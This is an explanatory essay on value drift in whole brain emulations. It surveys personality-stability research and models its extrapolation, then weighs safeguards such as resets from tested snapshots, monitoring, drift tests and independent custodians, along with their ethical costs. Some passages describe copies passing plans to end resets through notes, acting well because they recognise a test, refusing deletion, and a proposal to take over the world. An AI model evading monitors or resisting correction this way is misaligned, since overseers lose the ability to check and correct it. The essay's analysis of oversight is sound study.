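Psychologists measure changes in personality in two main ways. They look at whether the average changes, for example whether most people become calmer with age, and at rank-order stability, which is how far people keep their positions relative to each other. They express rank-order stability as a correlation between two tests of the same people, where 1 means nobody changed places and 0 means the first result doesn't help predict the second. This correlation can miss a change that affects everybody, because it would still be 1 if everyone became colder by the same amount.

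*Personality Stability and Change* (Bleidorn et al., 2022) pooled the results of long-running studies. Rank-order stability increased until about the age of 25 and then levelled off, while average emotional stability kept rising throughout life. Narrow traits were less stable than broad ones, which is a problem for a project that needs a trait as specific as honesty about one's own mistakes.

People tend to underestimate these changes. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change over a lifetime. Participants expected the five main personality traits to change less than almost anything else on the list. But in data on 166,971 people from four countries, average levels of these traits changed as much as life satisfaction, health and income, and often more.

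People also underestimate how much they will change. In 2013 Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson published studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some described how much their personality, values or tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much theirs would change in the next ten. At every age, people remembered more change than others of the same age predicted. On average, participants would pay $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform now. Some may have exaggerated how much they had changed in the past, but a volunteer's promise that centuries of life won't change them is still very weak evidence that they will stay the same.

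The longest study of personality found hardly any stability. In 1950 Scottish teachers rated 1,208 children aged 14 on six characteristics, such as perseverance and self-confidence. Mathew Harris and colleagues traced many of them more than 60 years later, and 174 took part again at an average age of 77. In the main analysis, published in 2016, the early ratings did not reliably predict the later ones. A more complex analysis, which allowed for differences between raters, found some stability in how steady people's moods were. But the children were still maturing at 14. Teachers had also rated the children, whereas the adults rated themselves or had a friend rate them, so some of the apparent change was probably disagreement between raters.

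Fewer studies have followed values for decades, and their results differ. E. Lowell Kelly tested engaged couples in the 1930s and again nearly 20 years later, and their scores on a values questionnaire at the two times had a correlation of about 0.5. Political views can last much longer. Theodore Newcomb found in the 1930s that many women from conservative families became more liberal while studying at Bennington College in Vermont. When he and two colleagues followed them up about 50 years later, most were still liberal, and their views correlated with their earlier ones at roughly 0.8 after correction for measurement error.

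The women in the Bennington study had often chosen husbands and friends who agreed with them, which probably helped keep their views stable. An emulation that left its friends behind would lose that support. The study also shows how fast a new community can change someone's politics, since the students' views changed in only about four years at the college.

A personality test would be a poor way to check an emulation's values. Peter Hatemi and Brad Verhulst found in *Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits* that changes in people's personalities over ten years did not predict changes in their political attitudes. An emulation could therefore stay as friendly and conscientious as ever while its political aims changed.

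### From ten years to a thousand

The adults in Hatemi and Verhulst's study had correlations of between 0.73 and 0.80 on the four personality scales over the ten years. Suppose the figure for some trait is 0.8, and that the same proportion of the remaining similarity disappears every decade. Then

correlation after t years = 0.8<sup>t/10</sup>

A ten-year correlation of 0.8 compounds to 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.11, over a century. If a project chose someone two standard deviations more honest than average, we should expect them to be only about 0.2 standard deviations above average after a century. The result is sensitive to the starting figure. Replication Index's *Personality over time* (2021) estimates from early studies that the correlation is 0.96 over one year, which compounds to about 0.65 over ten years and less than 0.02 over a century.

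Chris Fraley and Brent Roberts proposed in 2005 that some influences on personality stay constant throughout life, so the correlation levels off before it reaches zero. If half of the variation between people is permanent and the rest fades, a ten-year correlation of 0.8 requires

correlation after t years = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6<sup>t/10</sup>

This also starts at 1 and falls to 0.8 after ten years, but it never drops below 0.5, so the honest person would still be about one standard deviation above average after a century. The permanent share may be larger than half. Replication Index's *Open SOEP* (2019) cites a 2016 analysis by Ivana Anusic and Ulrich Schimmack that puts it at about 70% after removing measurement error.

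The last column of the table adds a third possibility, in which the "permanent" half is really fading by 1% every decade.

| Years | All similarity fades | Half is permanent | Half fades by 1% a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 60 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 300 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | Almost 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

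It is hard to tell from short studies whether personality change keeps compounding or leaves a permanent share untouched, because measurement error can look like a permanent share. *Do students’ personality traits change during medical training?* gives average correlations of 0.675 between years 1 and 3 and 0.692 between years 3 and 6. If change simply compounded, the correlation between years 1 and 6 would be 0.675 × 0.692, or 0.47. The actual figure was 0.56. A permanent share would explain the difference, but so could measurement error, which lowers the 0.56 once and the product of two correlations twice. If about 17% of the variation in scores was error, which is ordinary for a questionnaire, compounding alone would give 0.56.

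A 60-year study should be better at telling the first two models apart, since they then predict correlations of 0.26 and 0.52. But the Scottish study was too small, and its measures too different, to do this. If teachers' ratings and self-ratings would correlate at only 0.3 even when describing the same person on the same day, the predictions shrink to about 0.08 and 0.16. The gap between them is then about 0.08, which is also how much chance typically moves a correlation in a sample of 174 people.

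Better studies could show which of the first two models is closer to the truth for a human lifetime. They still couldn't show what happens over a thousand years, because the second and third models differ by only 0.03 after 60 years but by 0.32 after 1,000, and no human study can run long enough to detect such a slow change.

It is also unclear whether the permanent half would stay permanent in software. In a living person, it may partly reflect genes, which influence the brain throughout life, and circumstances such as a native country or a long marriage. A scan would copy the effects genes had already had on the brain. Unless the builders also modelled the genes' continuing effects, that influence would stop, and the emulation might drift further than any living person does.

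Changes in the average are no easier to extrapolate. If emotional stability rose by a tenth of a standard deviation every decade for 300 years, the typical emulation would end up calmer than 99.9% of people at the start. Someone so hard to upset might be slow to respond to an emergency. The rise would more likely level off, but nobody knows at what level.

### Inflexible minds and crowded memories

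Hanson argues that brains, like other complex systems that adapt to their surroundings, become less flexible as they gain experience. He expects most working emulations to be near their peak at a subjective age of 50 or more, but within "a subjective few centuries" they could no longer compete with younger ones and would have to retire.

This is hard to test on people, because their brain tissue ages while they gain experience, but software can gain experience without aging. In 2014 Michael Ramscar and colleagues trained simple learning models on increasing amounts of text. The models with more experience did worse on some tasks in much the same way as older people, because they had more to search through and more old associations to overcome.

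Artificial neural networks can also lose the ability to learn. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues trained networks on thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring them to distinguish two kinds of picture. In one test, accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th, about the level of a much simpler network. The researchers largely prevented this by continually resetting a few of the least-used units. The decline supports Hanson's view that a learning system can wear out without any physical decay, but these networks learn very differently from brains, so it doesn't show that a person would lose the ability to learn after 200 years.

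If Hanson is right, an old emulation's values might also become harder to change, which would limit drift. Its employers would then have to choose between an old mind with settled values and a younger one that learns faster. But an emulation's values could still change after it becomes less able to learn new skills. A person who is too inflexible to learn a new programming language can still turn bitter after a few bad years.

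Running out of room for memories is probably less of a problem. Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that people add lasting memories at about two bits a second. At 16 waking hours a day, that is about 1.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> bits over 342 years. Even at one bit each, the brain's roughly 10<sup>14</sup> synapses could hold about 7,000 times as much. Real memories don't fill synapses one bit at a time, and confusion between similar memories is more likely to be the practical limit. After 300 years of weekly meetings, an emulation would have attended about 15,000 and might struggle to remember which one a particular decision came from.

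### When is a change of values a loss?

Not all value drift is bad. In an online discussion about uploading, one person told a man that his five-year-old self would probably want him to spend much more on sweets and toys. The man replied that he had wanted to play with swords at that age and still did. Few of us think our childhood selves should have been able to veto our adult values, even if we keep some of our old interests.

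Keeping values fixed would also have drawbacks. A well-educated European born in 1684 would be 342 years old in 2026. If their values had not changed since early adulthood, they might well accept slavery and think that heretics belong in prison. An emulation with perfectly stable values would likewise preserve the moral mistakes of its own time.

People usually approve of how their values have changed. A sceptic in the same discussion doubted that this shows most drift is improvement. He put the approval down mostly to circular reasoning, since we judge our present values by our present values. He guessed that this accounts for 70% of the approval and self-justification for another 20%, leaving only 10% that reflects changes our earlier selves would have accepted. He had no data for these numbers, but there is evidence for the self-justification. In 2001 Anne Wilson and Michael Ross described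 students who rated themselves twice. The ratings did not improve, but by the second time the students remembered their earlier selves as worse than they had rated them at the time, and believed they had improved.

An emulation's approval of its own changes is therefore weak evidence that they are good. Asking its earlier self would be more informative. Humans can't do this, but an emulation's operators could start an old snapshot and tell it what its later self believes. The snapshot might reject a good change at first because it hadn't had the experiences that led to it. If it accepted the change after hearing the reasons, that would be some evidence that the change came from learning, although a very persuasive later self could also talk it into accepting a bad change. There would be less reason to trust the change if the later self could give no reasons for it, or if it had followed a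 software fault or years of loneliness.

An emulation's values can change in steps that each earlier self accepts and still end up as values the first self would hate. Suppose that every decade an emulation becomes slightly more willing to deceive people for a good cause. At 50 it might approve of the person it will be at 60, and at 60 of the person it will be at 70, but by 340 it might routinely lie to everyone. To catch this, the operators would have to compare the emulation with its original self as well as with its version from a decade earlier.

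### Ten thousand years of thought

Some proposals in AI safety would leave important decisions to whatever a person would conclude after thinking for thousands of years. On a forum for AI alignment researchers, one participant objected that this risks value drift. He distinguished thinking that solves a problem from thinking that changes the thinker's values. Asking what a copy of him would do after reflecting on morality for ten thousand years relies on the second kind. He thought it would be much safer to give each of ten copies a theorem to work on for a subjective week.

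Part of the difference is that outsiders can check a proof, whoever produced it, so it doesn't matter much whether the copy's values changed along the way. No similar check exists for a conclusion about what is good. If the copy announced after ten thousand years that human suffering doesn't matter, people with ordinary human values would have no neutral way to tell whether it had discovered a moral truth or its values had drifted.

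Another participant suggested that the copy could spend its first few years working out how to prevent drift. The objector expected that he would fail with only the simulation's resources, though he thought a group might do better. He also compared the plan to locking AI safety researchers in a house without internet for ten years. He said everyone would see the flaws in that, but people become less critical when it is called a simulation. The other participant replied that the real world will soon be strange enough to distort people's values too, so a carefully designed virtual world might be safer.

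A third participant proposed copying a pleasant town and moving in at least 30 people, ideally a few hundred, including friends and family. For the five years or so he had in mind, this would address the worry about isolation much better than the house does. It is much less convincing for ten thousand years. People have farmed for about that long, and in that time farming societies have developed thousands of moral codes and religions, many of which the societies' founders would have found abhorrent.

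## Proposed safeguards

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposes keeping emulations trustworthy by replacing them before they have time to change.

### Short runs from a tested snapshot

Operators would save a snapshot of an emulation whose motives seemed good. They would start copies from it, test them exhaustively, put them in staged situations and monitor the software that runs them. If the copies proved loyal, the operators could start any number of others from the same snapshot, all with the same motives. Each would work briefly and consent to being deleted, and a fresh copy would replace it.

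The method would also get more work out of an emulation. People's output varies a lot with tiredness, distraction and boredom, so operators could take the snapshot when the emulation is working at its best and start every short task from there. No copy would run long enough to need sleep. If a task required background knowledge, one copy could acquire it and the operators could save a new snapshot of that copy.

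Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of copies who will sacrifice themselves for shared aims, and he expects such groups to outcompete others. Cheap copying would push emulations' wages down to the cost of their hardware, so a group with even a modest advantage could outbid everyone else for computers. A country that banned superorganisms might fall behind one that allowed them. Shulman gives the example of a war in which the attacker destroys its enemy but loses 90% of its own population. Ordinary people would regard that as a disaster, but a superorganism could replace its dead members with copies on new hardware.

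Copies of one snapshot could staff a police force whose loyalties never changed. That force could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. The first round of tests would be critical, because any fault they missed would be in every copy.

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are harder to achieve than Shulman thinks, and less necessary. A mind's values may not sit in a small, separate part of it, so finding and removing differences between copies could be difficult. Emulations could instead coordinate through property, contracts and trade, as people already do, and could agree to the terms of their lives before being copied. Hanson accepts that this would favour people who take such deals calmly, but thinks it would require much less selection than devotion to a superorganism would.

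His most important objection is that copies doing different jobs adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A project that kept only one snapshot would have a generalist who was worse at each job than a specialist. Shulman's new snapshots partly solve this, but they also save everything else that changed during training. An emulation that spent ten years learning surgery could also have become cynical about patients in that time. Short runs limit drift within each task, but the operators would have to repeat the tests for every new snapshot.

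Resetting also erases good reasons for changing one's mind. If a copy notices after 40 minutes that the project's plan is dangerous, the next copy starts out believing in the plan.

### Notes from one copy to the next

An emulation that is regularly reset could still leave notes for the next copy. In an online discussion, someone proposed emulating a "Gandhi-Einstein", an ethical and brilliant scientist, at very high speed, with the mission of taking over the world and making it safe. The operators would reset the emulation every subjective hour, and it could pass information to its next version only as a virtual book or library.

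Other participants soon pointed out that each new copy has to read what the earlier ones wrote. Someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through 15,000 in an hour, so if every copy adds 500 words, the book takes the whole hour to read after 30 resets. Summaries would help, but somebody has to decide what to leave out. A longer interval would help too, and one participant guessed that a subjective week would be safe.

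The notes could also carry a change of values. A copy might decide that it objected to the resets and write down a plan for ending them. Suppose each copy has a one in 10,000 chance of doing this, independently of the others. Over a subjective year of hourly resets, the chance that at least one does it is

1 − 0.9999<sup>8,766</sup> ≈ 58%

At a speed factor of 1,000, that year takes less than nine hours. The operators could read the notes before passing them on, but 500 words take about two minutes to read and a new copy finishes every 3.6 seconds. To keep up, they would need about 33 people reading without a break, or they would have to pause the emulation between runs and lose most of its speed.

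One participant asked how anyone could know that an hour was short enough to prevent drift. Another answered that nobody needed to be certain, since an hour gives less opportunity for drift than a thousand years. That is true of each copy, but the book keeps accumulating for as long as the project lasts.

### A virtual town, or a very small task

The proposal to copy a pleasant town and fill it with friends and family would instead let the emulations live for years without resets, in surroundings normal enough to keep them well. The forum commenter who suggested it thought that one person alone in a crudely rendered world would probably go mad. An AI system would supply details such as running water, stocked shops and a working internet. The commenter imagined a research team one week ahead of its rivals that needed about five years to think, which implies running the emulations at about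 260 times normal speed.

A town like this would address isolation, monotony and poor sensory input at once. But the commenter assumed that an AI had already solved uploading. If scanning still destroys the brain, a researcher could bring her husband only if he had already died or was willing to die, and she couldn't ethically bring her children at all. A town of volunteers who had left their families behind would be much more like an Antarctic station.

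Somebody would also have to write the town's first rules. Another participant in the thread said the rules would need to cover who joins, how members deal with each other, how the group reaches a decision when members disagree, and when the rules can change. A bad start could spoil relations before the group had worked out how to repair them. The participant most worried about drift thought that planning such a project would require many psychologists and some anthropologists.

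He preferred short tasks whose answers outsiders can check, such as the theorems, but most questions about what a project should do next don't fit that description.

Someone else in the thread suggested a compromise for those questions, in which the operators would run several copies with slightly different starting conditions, for anything from a week to 10,000 years, and check how far their answers agreed before reading them. Wide disagreement would be a useful warning, but agreement is harder to interpret because copies of one person have the same blind spots and may all drift the same way.

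### Choosing people and caring for damaged emulations

Carefully selecting the person to be scanned could prevent some harms. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) recommends that the first person emulated have no brain injury or mental disorder, relate well to their community and be able to describe how they feel. That last ability matters because the operators would rely heavily on the emulation's own account of its condition.

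The candidate should also have accepted the idea of being an emulation. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey about preserving people for possible revival, one respondent expected that a faithful emulation of someone with philosophical objections to emulation would be unhappy to learn what it was, unless the person had accepted the possibility beforehand. A project could discuss this with a candidate for months, which would cost little compared with a scan.

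Even an emulation of a well-chosen person could be damaged. Linssen and Koene want a minimum set of standard fidelity tests, but these can reveal damage only after someone has run the emulation. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap and surveyed the field's ethics in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), told Live Science that flawed scans might produce brain-damaged emulations "we have a duty to take care of". He said the builders might have no right to switch them off, and he was unsure whether they could store them while trying to make a better version.

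A damaged emulation could be paused and stored until someone can repair it. It wouldn't suffer while paused, and hospitals have no equivalent for patients awaiting a cure. But the repair might never come, particularly if the company went bankrupt or lost interest once it had a working version. Finding the fault might also require running the damaged emulation repeatedly, in distress each time. And if the repair changed a great deal, the person who woke up might not be the one the builders had promised to help.

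Sandberg told Gizmodo that an emulation might have a life not worth experiencing and be unable to express its wishes. This makes consent difficult, but a directive written before the scan would help. In it, the person could state whether they would rather be stored, deleted or kept running if they woke up confused or in pain, and how many repair attempts they would accept. Because people can't foresee every kind of damage, they should also name somebody to decide for them.

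Sandberg advises assuming that an emulation can suffer, even if there is doubt. He also asks whether it has a right to live in real time. A right to spend at least some time at human speed would protect its relationships as well as its sanity.

### Raising the speed in steps, and starting with animals

Starting an emulation at human speed would give its builders time to notice problems. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a fictional company that lets an emulation's abilities grow only gradually, a policy the company calls "incremental scaling". A real project could apply the same policy to speed.

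Suppose the operators double the speed each time the emulation has stayed well for a subjective year. Going from human speed to a speed factor of 1,024 takes ten doublings, and the clock time needed is

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/512 ≈ 2 years

Half of the delay comes from the first year, at human speed. The last stage, at a speed factor of 512, takes only 17 hours, which is too short for a proper psychiatric assessment. If the staff extended that stage to a month of clock time, the emulation would live through 43 years. They would do better to pause the emulation after each subjective year and take as long as they need to assess the results.

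This schedule would reveal problems that depend on speed, such as lagging graphics or slow replies, and any breakdown that develops within ten years. It can't reveal what happens after that, and once the last doubling is complete, another ten subjective years would pass in three and a half days.

Researchers could find some faults by testing emulated animals before putting any human at risk. Sandberg told Live Science that researchers would probably emulate animals before humans. An emulated mouse could show whether simulated sleep restores alertness, whether a learning rule runs out of control and whether the hormones work. At 1,000 times normal speed, a two-year mouse life would take less than 18 hours. An emulated monkey could also show some effects of isolation, though isolating it would be hard to justify.

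Sandberg proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones, so pinching a simulated mouse's tail would be considered as cruel as pinching a real one's. He suggests giving virtual animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain system. That would be kinder but could make tests on emulated animals less informative, because pain affects what an animal learns and wants. Animal tests also couldn't show how it feels for a human emulation to know that its world is software, or whether a promise would still matter to it after 200 years.

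### How many test runs would detect drift?

Operators who let an emulation live for a long time need some way to tell whether its values have changed. They could start copies from an old snapshot and from the current one, put them in the same situations and compare average scores for, say, honesty. The standard formula for the number of runs needed from each snapshot is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

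Here d is the size of the drift in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no drift, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a drift of size d. For a drift of 0.2 standard deviations, n is about 392 runs per snapshot, or 784 in all. A drift of 0.5 would take 63 runs per snapshot.

The standard deviation in this calculation is the spread between runs of the same emulation, not between different people. Running the same emulation repeatedly averages out chance events within each run, such as a stray thought that makes a copy blurt something out, but not anything that all the runs share.

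Mood is the simplest example. If the operators saved the current snapshot on a bad morning, all 392 copies start in a bad mood. If ordinary day-to-day variation has a standard deviation of 0.2 on the same scale, comparing one old snapshot with one current snapshot would indicate drift about 63% of the time when none had occurred. More runs from the same two snapshots would raise that rate, because they would measure the difference in mood more precisely. Using snapshots from more days would fix this. Four runs from each of 98 daily snapshots, for both the old and current versions, would account for moods and still have about a 74% chance of detecting a real drift of 0.2.

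Other problems remain however many days the operators use. Every copy has the same scanning errors, and the situations may be badly chosen. The current version may behave well because it recognises the test. It also knows things that the old version doesn't, so if it trusts the director less, the reason may be that the director has since lied to it rather than that its values have changed.

Each run also starts a mind, which the operators then end unless they store or retire it. Testing once per subjective year for a century would take 39,592 runs, even if the operators tested the old snapshot only once. On average, about five of the 100 yearly tests would give a false alarm if nothing had changed.

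The strength of the moral objection to test runs depends partly on whether repeated runs of one person count as much as runs of different people. In *Replication Ethics* (2017), the physicist Adrian Kent imagines that we can scan several terminally ill 21-year-olds and emulate the rest of their lives. We could run Alice's life N times, or run N different lives once each, all equally good and with no effect on the outside world. Someone who thinks that N identical lives add little to one might object less to identical test runs, but these would be useless for testing because they would all give the same result. Runs provide information only if they differ, and the more they differ, the harder it is to treat them as one life.

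Operators could create fewer extra minds by studying the emulation's ordinary work first and using test runs only when something looked wrong. The emulation could also try to limit its own drift. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* suggests that an upload would have to keep studying the person it was copied from to continue understanding that person's goals. After a destructive scan, it would have only old snapshots and records to study, and it might learn to predict what its younger self would say without still agreeing.

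### Who protects the emulation from its operators?

All these plans give the operators enormous power. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) compares an emulation to a small child because both depend on other people for survival, but an emulation has an adult's mind and might stay dependent for its whole existence. The paper quotes Sandberg's proposal that emulations should have strict privacy and legal protection or ownership of their hardware, which is in a sense their body. Encryption or tamper-resistant machines could help enforce this.

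The privacy Sandberg proposes for emulations conflicts with Shulman's plan to monitor their software directly, because nobody could inspect that software for drift. A compromise would be for an independent custodian to hold the encryption key, run agreed checks and tell the operators only the results.

Chomanski doubts that any single authority would be reliable, because the same imperfect people who might abuse emulations would staff it. He notes that several studies found no effect of child-protection investigations on children's wellbeing, and that researchers lack a good measure of how well ethics boards protect research subjects. He would rather let emulations pay competing protection agencies and leave any that served them badly.

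This depends on emulations having money and being able to leave. If Shulman is right about wages, most would earn just enough to pay for their hardware. A deeply depressed emulation might not look for a better agency, and one whose values had drifted might choose the agency that asked the fewest questions. Chomanski suggests that people could sign up with an agency before the scan, which seems better because a healthy person would then choose the terms.

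### When safeguards wrong the emulation

Bradley and Saad argue that making a mind safe can easily mean mistreating it. They imagine Emma, an emulation that a company called OpenMind builds from thousands of people's brain scans. OpenMind fakes opportunities for her to escape, erases her memory and adjusts her brain whenever she makes the wrong choice. One stage lasts about ten million subjective years, or just under two years of clock time.

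They list ten possible wrongs: creating Emma for such a purpose, destroying copies of her, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, spying on her, exploiting her, confining her, stunting her abilities and denying her any political voice. They add that there could be others nobody has thought of. They think OpenMind would have to justify what it did even if there were only a 1% chance that Emma had interests like a human's.

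Emma is an extreme case. A faithful emulation of one adult would not need millions of years of adjustment, and the adult could have agreed to the project. Such prior consent solves one problem Bradley and Saad raise, that Emma can't consent to the process that creates her capacity to consent. It doesn't solve the others. Consent has to be informed, which is hard if tests are secret, and agreeing once doesn't prove that the emulation still agrees after years of change.

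| Safeguard | Possible wrong | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing copies after short runs | Destruction | Store the copies or retire them to a slow speed, and let any copy refuse deletion |
| Staged situations | Deception | Agree beforehand on what the operators may fake, and explain each test afterwards |
| Watching the software | Surveillance | Let only an independent custodian see the details |
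| Rolling back changed values | Brainwashing | Argue with the emulation first, and keep the changed version |
| Limiting speed or contact | Stunting, confinement | Set review dates and allow visits and appeals |

Some of these safeguards create new problems. Bradley and Saad point out that saving backups to avoid destroying Emma may add to the wrong of creating her, and ask what would stop someone from eventually destroying the backups. Letting copies refuse deletion also undermines the plan to replace them before they drift, because those who refuse may be the ones who have changed most. The operators could pause such a copy while outsiders hear its case, but they would have to be willing to accept a decision in the copy's favor.

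Bradley and Saad quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel against the idea that a company could make up for the harm by giving the emulation plenty of pleasure. He says that you can't justify punching a colleague in the nose by pointing out that you once supported her pay rise. A reward for one copy also can't make up for a wrong to another, so a long and happy life for the main emulation would not compensate 784 test copies.

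A company might also defend its work on emulations by arguing that a less scrupulous rival would do worse. Bradley and Saad reply that if every company reasons this way, they create the race they fear. They think a global moratorium on advanced emulations and AI systems might be safest but perhaps unrealistic. They suggest exploring alternatives, including a tax that rises both with the evidence that a system has moral interests and with how badly its owner treats it. If each deleted test run cost money, a manager would have a reason to ask whether 63 runs would do instead of 392. But the cheaper test would be more likely to miss a small drift, and people outside the company would bear some of the risk.
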